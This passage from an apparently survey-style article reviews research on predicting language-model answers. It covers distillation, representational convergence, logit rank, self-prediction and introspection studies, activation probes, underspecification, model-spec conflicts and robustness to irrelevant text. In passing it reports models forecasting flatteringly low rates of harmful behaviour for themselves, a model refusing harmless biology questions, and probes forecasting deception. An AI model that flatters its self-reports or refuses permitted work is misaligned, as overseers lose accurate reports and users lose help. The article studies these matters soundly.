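Fine-tuned models also tend to favour the same numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and in all 15 usable pairs the tuned model chose numbers less evenly. When tuned models picked a number from 1 to 10, 7 was the most common answer in 28 of 33 tests.

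Later training can also move a model away from the usual answers. Parikh compared two DeepSeek models, V3-0324 and V3.2, which were built on the same base without separate pretraining runs, so the differences between them must come from later training. Their most common answers differed in 40 of 96 categories, and V3.2's average surprisal was twice as high, at 3.23 bits. Most of the gap in surprisal came from V3.2 giving a wider range of answers.

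Qiu and colleagues followed two post-training pipelines and found that models' answers generally kept growing more similar in meaning after supervised fine-tuning. Differences in structure, wording and formatting grew in some respects and shrank in others. Post-training can therefore increase both the behaviour that models share and the behaviour specific to each.

### Training on other models' outputs

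In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs or probabilities of a "teacher" model. DeepSeek trained V3-0324 this way, using outputs from one of its own reasoning models. If two models share a teacher, or one taught the other, they could end up with the same errors.

The clearest experiment used classifiers of particle-physics data rather than language models. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compared student models that learned from a teacher with identical models trained without one. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the distilled student repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than the same model trained alone. Distillation also removed many more mistakes than it added, so a student can become more accurate while copying some of its teacher's errors.

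Whether a student model copies its teacher's error can depend on how training measures the difference between the two models. *ErrOPD* (2026) used a teacher that had learned to cut lists short after the seventh item and did so in 48% of samples. Forward KL penalises the student for giving a low probability to something the teacher often writes, and after 42 steps of training with it, the student made the error in 25% of samples. Reverse KL weights each possible output by how often the student writes it, so an error the student almost never makes has little effect on training. The student trained with reverse KL never made the error in 800 samples from each run.

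These experiments show that distillation can spread errors, but not how often it has done so among leading chatbots. Finding out would require knowing which models the chatbots' developers used as teachers and, ideally, training the same student models without those teachers.

### Similar internal representations

Models may also agree because they represent the world in similar ways. A model turns each input into long lists of numbers, called representations, and uses them to compute its output. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a common one that reflects the world behind the data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

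The numbers in two models' representations aren't directly comparable, so researchers compare how similar inputs are to one another within each model. Neighbour overlap counts how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two models' similarities for all pairs of inputs.

Model size can distort these scores, because wider models can score higher by chance and deeper models offer more layers in which to find a good match. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for both effects by using shuffled data to estimate the score expected by chance, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains. After this correction, CKA no longer rose clearly with model size, but neighbour overlap still did. This suggests that as models get larger, their representations become more similar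 in which inputs they place closest together, but not necessarily in how they arrange the inputs overall.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the correction itself may have removed the trend in CKA, because of how it handles the best match across layers. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall arrangement converges.

Architecture alone can also produce high raw similarity scores. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. The trained models' representations were most similar on hard problems where their reasoning failed, so similar representations don't guarantee similar answers.

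Changing a model's representations can change its answers. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked four models factual questions and averaged the internal states that led to each answer. On questions a model had answered incorrectly, Rana then shifted the model's internal state by the difference between the averages for the wrong and right answers. Shifts near the end of the network produced the right answer 83–97% of the time, compared with 2–4% for random shifts of the same size.

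When two models gave different answers, each model's internal state was usually closer to the average state for the answer it gave. The experiment shows that internal states affect answers within one model. To test whether similar representations cause agreement, researchers would have to make two models' representations more or less alike and see whether the models then agreed more or less often.

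### Linear relations between prompts

A different approach looks for common structure in the probabilities that models give to text. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied what they call the extended logit matrix. Each model has its own matrix, with one row per prompt. Each column combines a continuation of the prompt with a possible next token. The entry for prompt h, continuation f and next token z is

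L(z | h, f) = ln P(z | h, f) − the average of ln P over all possible next tokens.

A row therefore describes how the model would carry on from one prompt after many different continuations.

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of its rows that can be scaled and added together to produce all the others. If prompt A's row is 2, 0 and −2, prompt B's is 0, 4 and 2, and prompt C's is 1, 2 and 0, then C's row is half of A's plus half of B's, so the three rows have rank 2. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) describes low rank in the same way, with a small set of basis prompts whose rows combine to give every other row.

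Real matrices are only approximately low rank. Golowich and colleagues built matrices from up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations and found that low-rank matrices approximated them well for a wide range of models. As the rank increased, the approximation error shrank in much the same way for small and large matrices, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to the prompts they tested. The pattern was absent in an untrained model and emerged early in pretraining in OLMo 1B.

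A precise description can take more than a handful of prompts, despite the word "low". In the second paper's test on OLMo 2 1B, the average error fell so slowly that using ten times as many basis rows would reduce it by only about a fifth.

The relations between prompts are also similar across models. If prompt C's row is roughly half of prompt A's plus half of prompt B's in one model, the same tends to be true in others. Golowich and colleagues compared the linear relations in different models' matrices and found substantial overlap. Within one model, many of the relations also held when random sequences of tokens replaced the normal continuations, so they seem to depend more on the prompts than on the continuations.

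Two models can have the same relations between prompts and still give different answers. If a second model's entries for A, B and C all have the opposite sign to the first model's, C's row is still half of A's plus half of B's, but the second model disfavours every token that the first favours. Low rank therefore better explains why some answers help predict others, as in the anchor-question method, than why models choose the same answer.

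## Asking the model to predict itself

Instead of polling other models, we can ask the target model what it would do. For a short question this gains nothing, because we could just ask the question itself. A prediction is more useful when the situation takes a lot of work to set up, such as a long task with tools and simulated users, or when measuring how often the model does something would take hundreds of runs.

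So far, models have been poor at predicting their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model in their tests to predict how often it would show a given behaviour, and compared these forecasts with predictions from other sources.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the target's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The target, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The target, given its own measured rates in other situations | 0.19 |
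| A different model, given the same record of the target | 0.28 |
| The target, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The target, given the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, given the exact questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information improved the forecasts, but asking the target model about itself only made the answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the test of giving in to users' objections, Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rate of zero for every subject, so its predictions can't show which subjects it gives in on most.

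On the test where other models' behaviour did not help predict the target's, the target's own forecast was hardly better (0.11), even when it was shown the opening of each task. Self-prediction might be expected to help most where models differ most, and in the tests of whether agents break the policies they are given, up to about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to each model.

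Unlike the other figures, getting the 0.53 depends on someone having run the other models in the same situation. If nobody has, only forecasts are available, and the best of them in these tests reached 0.35.

Strong models can mispredict their own answers even on simple questions. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. Adding a short misleading statement to one arithmetic problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine trials out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted no change. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code would call a function from a list of common ones, but only one of its five samples did.

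Raw accuracy can hide such failures. If edits change a model's answer 5% of the time, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting that its answer won't change. Zeng and colleagues therefore score models by how much they improve on a simple rule like this. Current models do better than the rule but are still far from perfect.

### Training a model to predict itself

Training can make self-prediction much better. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave models a prompt and asked them to predict a property of their response, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. A model therefore couldn't succeed by just responding to the prompt. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

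The experiment had three steps:

1. Train one model, M1, on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour.
2. Train a second model, M2, on the same number of examples of M1's behaviour.
3. Ask both models about M1's behaviour on tasks that neither saw in training.

If M1 relied only on patterns in the examples, M2 should do about as well. If M1 did better, that would suggest it has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider with the same examples lacks.

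| Target | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Before training, GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly only 32.6% of the time, about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. More training examples didn't close the gap between the two models, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

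The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data contained no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour, yet its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. For example, it might predict the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" by internally producing "Fuji" and then picking out the "u".

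This would explain where self-prediction failed, because a model may be able to work out its next word internally but not a whole story. Trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response.

Models were also no better than an outside model with enough examples at predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway them. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, reached 76.5%.

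Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training on newer models and found the same limit. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reported and actual rates of behaviour across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Training models directly on those rates also changed their behaviour, so the models partly learned to describe how they had behaved before the training.

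### The objection from similarity

M1 might not need privileged access to predict its own behaviour better than M2 does. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and every model is more like itself than like any other model. If a model's reports reflect only what models of its kind tend to do, they will still fit its own behaviour best.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this on 21 open models, without fine-tuning them. They used pairs of sentences that differed in one feature, which made one sentence grammatical and the other not. A model's direct preference was

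ln P(sentence 1) − ln P(sentence 2),

where P is the probability the model gives to the sentence. For its reported preference, they asked the model about the sentences' grammar and compared the probabilities of the possible replies. They then correlated model A's reported preferences with model B's direct preferences for every pair of models, including each model with itself.

The most informative pairs were versions of the same OLMo 2 model trained from different random seeds, which set a network's starting weights. Such models have nearly identical preferences, but neither has access to the other's internal state. In this invented example, the correlation is 0.2 times the similarity between A and B, plus 0.1 from privileged access when A and B are the same model.

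| Model B | Similarity to A | Correlation from similarity alone | Correlation with privileged access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Same model, different seed | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| A itself | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

In both columns, A appears to predict itself better than the unrelated model predicts it. Its advantage over the version from another seed is almost zero (0.01) if only similarity matters, but clear (0.11) if A has privileged access.

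The real results looked like the first of these columns. A model's reports fitted its own preferences no better than they fitted the preferences of a version trained from another seed. The fit was significantly worse only for unrelated models, by 0.03. After adjusting for how similar two models' direct preferences were, Song and colleagues found that models' reports matched their own preferences slightly less well than expected. The result was the same when models chose between two ways of continuing a text, even when the text was nonsense and neither continuation was correct.

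Blandfort and Pawar found something similar for behaviour. When models could see the exact questions, their forecasts correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

Song's result doesn't refute Binder's, because the untrained models' reports correlated only weakly with any model's preferences. No correlation exceeded 0.25, even between a model's reports and its own preferences, so an advantage in self-prediction would be hard to detect. Repeating Binder's experiment with M2 as a version of M1 from another seed could reconcile the two studies. If M2 then predicted M1 as well as M1 predicted itself, similarity would explain the gap Binder found.

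### Later tests of privileged access

Later training experiments mostly support the sceptics. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change something they had done. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a function's range in 26 of 30 responses when the parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

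They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and on data about each other. The model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the one trained on its own. Claude Opus 4.8 only read the conversation, without such training, and was about as accurate as the two Qwen models that had learned to predict themselves. Zeng and colleagues also trained models from three open families to predict themselves better, but found no consistent sign that the gains came from privileged access.

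*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped outside models predict that behaviour more than explanations by models from other families did, even when those other models were stronger. The model's access to its own written reasoning may account for some of this advantage, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, showed it too. Because the other explainers came from different families, the advantage could still be due to similarity between the explainer and the model being explained.

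Some apparent successes don't require access to the model's internal state. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Simple classifiers (probes) given only the input words' initial representations predicted the labels as well as the models did, or better. When the labels were unrelated to the text's meaning, the models did little better than always choosing the more common label.

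Singh and colleagues, who did not rerun Binder's experiment, accept that a model could predict itself by simulating its own processing, and that this would count as privileged access. But they argue that introspection also requires the model to represent its own internal states. Lindsey (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey thinks models predict themselves better than other models predict them because they can use their own learned abstractions, but that this doesn't show they are aware of their own processing. Lindsey prefers to call the ability self-modelling.

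Which name is right matters little for prediction. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a more practical standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, counting a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same or less computation. In their test, models judged the temperature setting behind their own sentences no better than other models did, and nearly always called it high when the prompt had asked for a "crazy" sentence. Binder's short-response tasks would offer a forecaster little by this standard, because running the prompt takes about as much computation as asking the model to predict its answer, and gives the actual answer.

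### Prediction from internal activations

Someone with access to the target's weights can predict its answers from its activations instead of asking it. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained a linear probe to predict the answer Llama-3.1-8B would reach after writing out an explanation. The probe used the model's activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough to train the probe.

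The probe made a prediction only when its confidence was above a threshold. Ashok and May set the threshold on a separate group of questions so that at least 90% of the predictions above it were right. Below it, the model wrote its answer as usual. Across 27 text-classification datasets, this reduced the computation needed to generate answers by 65% on average and never lowered task accuracy by more than 1.4%. When the probe was trained only on other datasets, it reduced computation by 81%, and accuracy fell by 2.3% on average.

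The same method predicted whether the model would refuse a request. On a set of harmful and harmless requests, the probe made confident predictions in 83% of cases, and over 90% of those were right. But Ashok and May found that probes did worse on longer answers and could not predict whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong.

Other researchers have had some success at predicting correctness, though long reasoning makes this harder. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), when GPT-OSS-20B was set to reason at length, a linear probe on the model scored 0.64 (guessing would score 0.5) at ranking questions it would get right above those it would get wrong. A small neural network scored 0.76, so some of the information was still there in a form the linear probe couldn't use.

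*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes of this kind that estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong. They worked well on data like their training data, but on other data they almost never beat a simple score that needs no training.

*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) predicts something broader than a single label. The researchers sampled four answers from Qwen3.5-9B for each of 500,000 chat prompts and averaged the model's activations over the words of each answer. They then trained separate models, which they call metamodels, to predict this average from the activations on the prompt alone. An R² of 1 would mean a perfect prediction, and an R² of 0 would mean the metamodel does no better than predicting the same average for every prompt.

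| Prompts | Linear metamodel | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| New chats from the training source | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| WeirdChat, a catalogue of unexpected model behaviour | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| IFEval, a test of following instructions | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The forecasts got worse on prompts from outside the training source but still carried a lot of information. However, they describe activations rather than text. Averaging activations over an answer probably preserves its topic better than its details, so a forecast could score well without indicating whether the answer was yes or no.

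The forecasts did contain some information about behaviour. After adding some WeirdChat prompts to the training data, He and Jiralerspong used the forecasts to predict behaviours such as deception on other WeirdChat prompts. Predictions based on the neural network's forecasts were better than predictions made directly from the prompt's activations in all four groups of behaviour they tested, though some of the gains were small.

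Another model's activations predicted the target's answer activations almost as well as the target's own did. After training on 100,000 prompts, the metamodel predicted Qwen3.5's answer activations with an R² of 0.81 from the activations of an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.86 from Qwen3.5's own. For Gemma 4, the figures were 0.82 and 0.85. Much of what can be predicted about the answer from the prompt can therefore be predicted without running the target. Training the metamodel still requires the target's activations, but forecasting afterwards requires running only the other model.

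He and Jiralerspong also tried to forecast which prompts would produce the most varied answers. Such forecasts would help estimate the noise ceiling without repeated sampling. For Qwen3.5, the best rank correlation between forecast and actual variation was 0.83 on familiar chats and 0.63 on WeirdChat. For Gemma 4, it was only 0.37.

General-purpose tools for interpreting activations have been less useful. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three such tools while it predicted the effects of prompt edits, and none made its predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. When an edit changed the behaviour, one tool's descriptions stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

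### Choosing a method by access to the target

| Access to the target | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | Polling models that have been in the same situation | Misses what is specific to the target |
| None, and no model has been in the situation | Averaging several models' forecasts, made from the exact questions | Weak even in the best tests |
| A few queries | Anchor questions, or copying the closest reference model | Needs many stored answers from other models |
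| Unlimited queries | Running the question itself several times | Expensive for long tasks |
| Fine-tuning | Self-prediction training, for simple properties of short responses | Changes the model and doesn't extend to general tendencies |
| Weights and activations | A probe that predicts only when confident | Needs examples of the target's behaviour, and may fail on new kinds of question |

If a forecast can only come from the target model itself, it is better to show it the exact questions and ask how AI agents in general would behave. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, these forecasts were less flattering than the target's forecasts about itself and at least as accurate.

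A probe still requires the target to read the prompt, so it is most worthwhile when the target would write a long answer. Generating a one-word answer takes almost no compute beyond reading the prompt.

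## Why prediction weakens on unfamiliar questions

Prediction can get worse on a new kind of question even when nobody wrote it to mislead the models. Sometimes the models still agree and only the fitted rule needs correcting, but when they stop agreeing, polling itself becomes less accurate.

### Underspecification

Several models often fit the same training data equally well, and the data don't determine how those models will behave on new kinds of input. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* and argued that it is a common reason models fail in real use.

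One example is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns: the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease, and the number of days D for which they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D a day. This rate is 0.2 both for a disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and for one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. A forecaster can't distinguish the two from early case counts, but the first would peak with 30% of the population infected at once and the second with less than 5%. The pair of values the forecaster gets depends on where the fitting program happens to start.

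D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a simple neural network that they could analyse mathematically. Its prediction for an input x is

f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx),

where W is a table of random weights that never change, σ is a fixed function applied to each number in Wx, and θ is a list of weights that training adjusts. If θ contains more weights than there are training examples, countless choices of θ fit all the examples exactly, and training picks the one with the smallest weights overall.

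Suppose two people train very large networks of this kind on the same data, each with their own random W. The networks will have the same error on new data of the familiar kind, so test scores don't distinguish them, but the functions they have learned differ almost as much as that level of error allows. D'Amour and colleagues showed that adding the same small shift to every input could roughly triple the first network's error and leave the second's almost unchanged.

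They chose that shift to harm the first network, so the argument shows only that such shifts exist. But another of their experiments suggests that ordinary changes in the data can have a similar effect. They built 1,000 versions of a genetic predictor of eye pressure that all did about equally well on British participants in a health study. The versions' performance varied far more on participants from other backgrounds, and its rank correlation with their performance on the British group was only 0.135.

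Underspecification can make models that used to agree give different answers, unlike the more familiar problem of misleading training data, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. D'Amour and colleagues mention a classifier for skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. Any accurate model trained on those photographs would probably learn to use the marks, so different models would make the same mistakes on photographs without them. This case is easier for polling, because the reference models' wrong answers would still predict the target's.

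### One hundred versions of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave an early demonstration with a language model in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a small model by today's standards, to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The training runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer.

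Every version scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test, and two versions gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

The version that scored 0% always answered that the first sentence implied the second, as if a sentence implied anything one could build from its words. Because this part of the test had only two possible answers, that version agreed with the best one only where the best one was also wrong, on 33.8% of the swapped sentences. This is the most extreme pair, but it shows how far polling can fall from its usual 93%. Testing a target on a few swapped sentences would reveal this risk, which its score on the usual test would not.

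The versions split on only some unfamiliar questions. In the second test, they were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories of sentence pairs. Training had apparently settled how to treat those five, but not how to treat pairs with the same words in a different order. The bracket experiment by Li and colleagues produced a similar split, also with small models trained on a single task. Chatbots learn from much more varied data, so fewer kinds of question are likely to be completely new to them.

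### Predictable averages

Agreement often falls by a predictable amount. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared hundreds of image classifiers on familiar pictures and on changed ones, for example with artificial fog. Earlier research had found that a model's accuracy on the new pictures was often close to a linear function of its accuracy on the familiar ones. Baek and colleagues found that the rate at which two models agree follows nearly the same line:

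Φ⁻¹(rate on new pictures) = a × Φ⁻¹(rate on familiar pictures) + b.

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The points lie closer to a straight line on this scale.

For one set of foggy pictures, the line for agreement had a = 0.870 and b = −0.239, so two models that agree on 90% of familiar pictures should agree on about 81% of the foggy ones. The line for accuracy was almost the same (0.834 and −0.228), so a model that is right on 90% of familiar pictures should be right on about 80% of the foggy ones. Researchers can therefore estimate a model's accuracy on foggy pictures without an answer key for them, by fitting the agreement line and applying it to the model's accuracy on familiar pictures.

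The method works only when the points lie close to a line, and Baek and colleagues don't claim that they always do. They called the relationship strong if the line explained at least 95% of the variation, and in those cases their estimates were usually within about two percentage points of the true accuracy. On cancer-tissue images from different laboratories, the line explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% in agreement, and the average error was about five percentage points.

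*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extended the idea to large pretrained models. Language models with different pretraining, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, fell on the same line after fine-tuning on the same task. When the versions came from one pretrained model, the line for agreement matched the line for accuracy only if their final layers started from different random weights. Versions that differed only in the order or selection of their training examples stayed closer to their old rate of agreement, even as their accuracy fell. Because these versions were making the same mistakes, their agreement is a poor guide to their accuracy, but the answers of some are useful for predicting the answers of another.

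The paper also reports that the method was unreliable for pretrained models used without fine-tuning. People normally use chatbots without fine-tuning them for the task, so the method may not work for chatbots.

Where the line holds, it could also forecast how well polling will work, since copying a reference model's answers is right as often as the two models agree. But it can't identify which answers will differ. Suppose two target models each agree with a reference model on 81 of 100 new yes/no questions. If they differ from the reference on separate sets of 19 questions, they disagree with each other on 38, yet the forecast is the same for both.

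### Conflicts between values

Developers train chatbots partly to follow written specifications of how they should behave. If a specification doesn't settle a case, models can follow it equally well and still respond differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, searched for such cases on a large scale.

In one study, researchers had language models write more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. For example, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Twelve frontier models of the time responded to each request, and another model scored how strongly each response favoured each value, from 0 to 6. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and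 responses diverged widely across most of the models on more than 70,000.

The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, using three models as judges. The table shows how often a majority of the judges passed all five responses, and how often they flagged all five as non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Requests | All five passed | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
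| Wide disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Wide disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The first column falls partly because five very different responses are less likely to all pass. The rise in the second column is more informative, because with a clear specification, a wider range of responses should make it more likely that at least one passes. The researchers found that some rules contradicted each other, such as an instruction to assume good intentions and restrictions on risky information. In other cases, the specification allowed very different responses. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a firearm for self-defence, but only some suggested safer alternatives.

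This links disagreement to gaps in the specification but doesn't show that the gaps cause it. Showing causation would require closing a gap, retraining the models and measuring agreement again. The judges also agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.42). Some disagreements had other causes. For example, Claude 4 Opus refused harmless biology questions mainly because Anthropic had added a separate safety filter to that model.

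The 70,000 requests also don't indicate how often models diverge in ordinary use. The researchers designed the requests to be hard and rewrote many of them so that the user already leaned strongly towards one of the values.

On unfamiliar questions, a model from the same developer may be a more useful reference than it usually is. Claude models tended to favor ethical responsibility, Gemini models to favor emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok to favor efficiency. But OpenAI's models still differed widely from one another on more than 26,000 requests.

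### Changes of language and wording

A model's moral judgements mostly stay the same across languages. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight models about short stories in six languages. The same model's judgements in two languages had an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for two different models in the same language. So a target model's English answer about a story predicts its Japanese answer slightly better than another model's Japanese answer does. Both correlations are high partly because every model condemns the obvious wrongs. On contested stories, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.62.

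The word "yes" is less reliable in reply to a negative question. A "yes" to "Was what Finn did wrong?" means that it was wrong, but a "yes" to "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" could mean that it was or that it wasn't. Usage also differs between languages, and a Japanese speaker can say "yes" to a negative question to confirm the negative. Huang and colleagues read each reply twice, once by applying a fixed rule to the opening "yes" or "no" and once by having a model judge the whole sentence. The two readings conflicted in 3% of replies to plain questions and 31% of replies to negative ones.

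A predictor fitted on plain questions can therefore predict the wrong word even if every model's judgement has stayed the same. Predicting the judgement itself, such as "what Finn did was wrong", and recording the reference answers in that form too would be safer. The judgement that a given word expressed also varied by model, so the reference models' "yes" may not mean the same as the target's.

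Item response models transfer less well between languages. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted them separately to each language version of two tests, using answers from more than 100 open language models. The rank correlation between the questions' difficulty in one language and in another averaged about 0.5. On the mathematics test, it ranged from 0.72 for German and Russian to 0.19 for French and Telugu. For discrimination, the average was only about 0.1.

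Fitting the model separately to two halves of the group within one language gave similar results, so noise doesn't explain these low correlations. Dhar and colleagues traced much of the instability to particular questions that became unusually easy or hard in translation. An evaluator who has only English reference answers should therefore prefer the one-parameter version, which doesn't use discrimination, and check the translated questions individually.

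Small edits within one language can change answers too. *perturber* (2026) describes edits that someone could make by accident, such as doubling a space, making a typo or confusing similar words. A separate model had judged that each edit left the meaning unchanged. Swapping similar words changed around fifty answers on each model but barely affected overall accuracy, because the answers that became right roughly offset those that became wrong. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports the same pattern for paraphrased factual questions. On mathematics problems, stronger models and those that reasoned before answering were more stable.

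### Meaningless added text

An answer can change even when the question stays the same. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of test questions. They asked each question 20 times without this text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts, and compared how often the model was right. They ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

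If Δᵢ is the change in a model's chance of answering question i correctly, the average change can hide large movements in both directions. Suppose one question goes from 90% to 40% and another from 20% to 70%. The average change is zero, although each moved by 50 points. The researchers therefore also measured instability,

I = (1/N) × Σᵢ |Δᵢ|,

which is 50 points in this example. They subtracted the amount that random variation between samples would produce by itself. These are some of the results for MMLU-Pro, in percentage points:

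| Model | Average change | Instability | Average fall on the worst-hit 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Performance on most questions hardly changed. The tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that worsened most together accounted for 88% of the total change. When GPT-5.4 got worse on an MMLU-Pro question, it was usually because it made a calculation error.

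Other models' answers did not help predict which questions a model's answers would change on. The correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00 on MMLU-Pro (95% interval −0.02 to 0.02) and 0.00 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Sampling noise pulls such correlations towards zero, but the largest changes were much larger than the noise. So this disturbance seems to be specific to each model, and polling other models can't predict it even if they receive the same meaningless text.

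The target model's own record helps prediction a little. A model's answers tended to change more on questions it was already unsure about (a rank correlation of 0.21), but its uncertainty didn't predict whether the text would help or hurt. For GPT-5.4, different kinds of irrelevant text affected partly the same questions (a correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro). Other kinds of text included random web pages and a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 unrelated questions. The conversation caused the most instability, so reference answers collected in one long chat may differ from those collected in separate chats.

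Reasoning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and its average drop on the worst-hit questions shrank from 19.7 to 6.4 points. Post-training can make the problem worse. On an older version of the test, the drop on the worst-hit questions was 24.5 points for the base version of Gemma 4 12B and 40.7 points for the chat version.

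### Targets stronger than every reference model

Sometimes the questions are familiar but the target model is new. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt tested this by using the weaker half of their models as references and the top 30% as targets. The table shows the average error in the estimated total score, in percentage points, for this split and a random one. Each target answered 50 questions.

| Method | Random mix | Stronger targets |
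|---|---|---|
| Plain average on random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression from random questions to the total score | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Anchor questions with a regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| Item response model combined with weighted anchors | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Plain average corrected using the references | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression does badly partly because it pulls unusual results towards the old models' average. Suppose the old models' true scores average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a sample of 50 questions has a sampling error of about 7 points. The best rule for such models keeps about two thirds of the difference between a sample score and 50%, because the rest is probably luck. If a new model gets 90% of the sample right, the rule estimates its total score at 50 + (2/3) × 40 = 77%. If the model's true score is also 90%, that estimate is 13 points too low.

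This can't be the whole explanation. With 200 questions, the sampling error would halve and the same rule would be only about 4 points too low, but the regression's measured error was still 11.1 points. The patterns among the weaker models' answers probably don't hold for stronger ones. For example, a question that separates weak models from average ones is little help in predicting the answers of a model strong enough to get such questions right easily.

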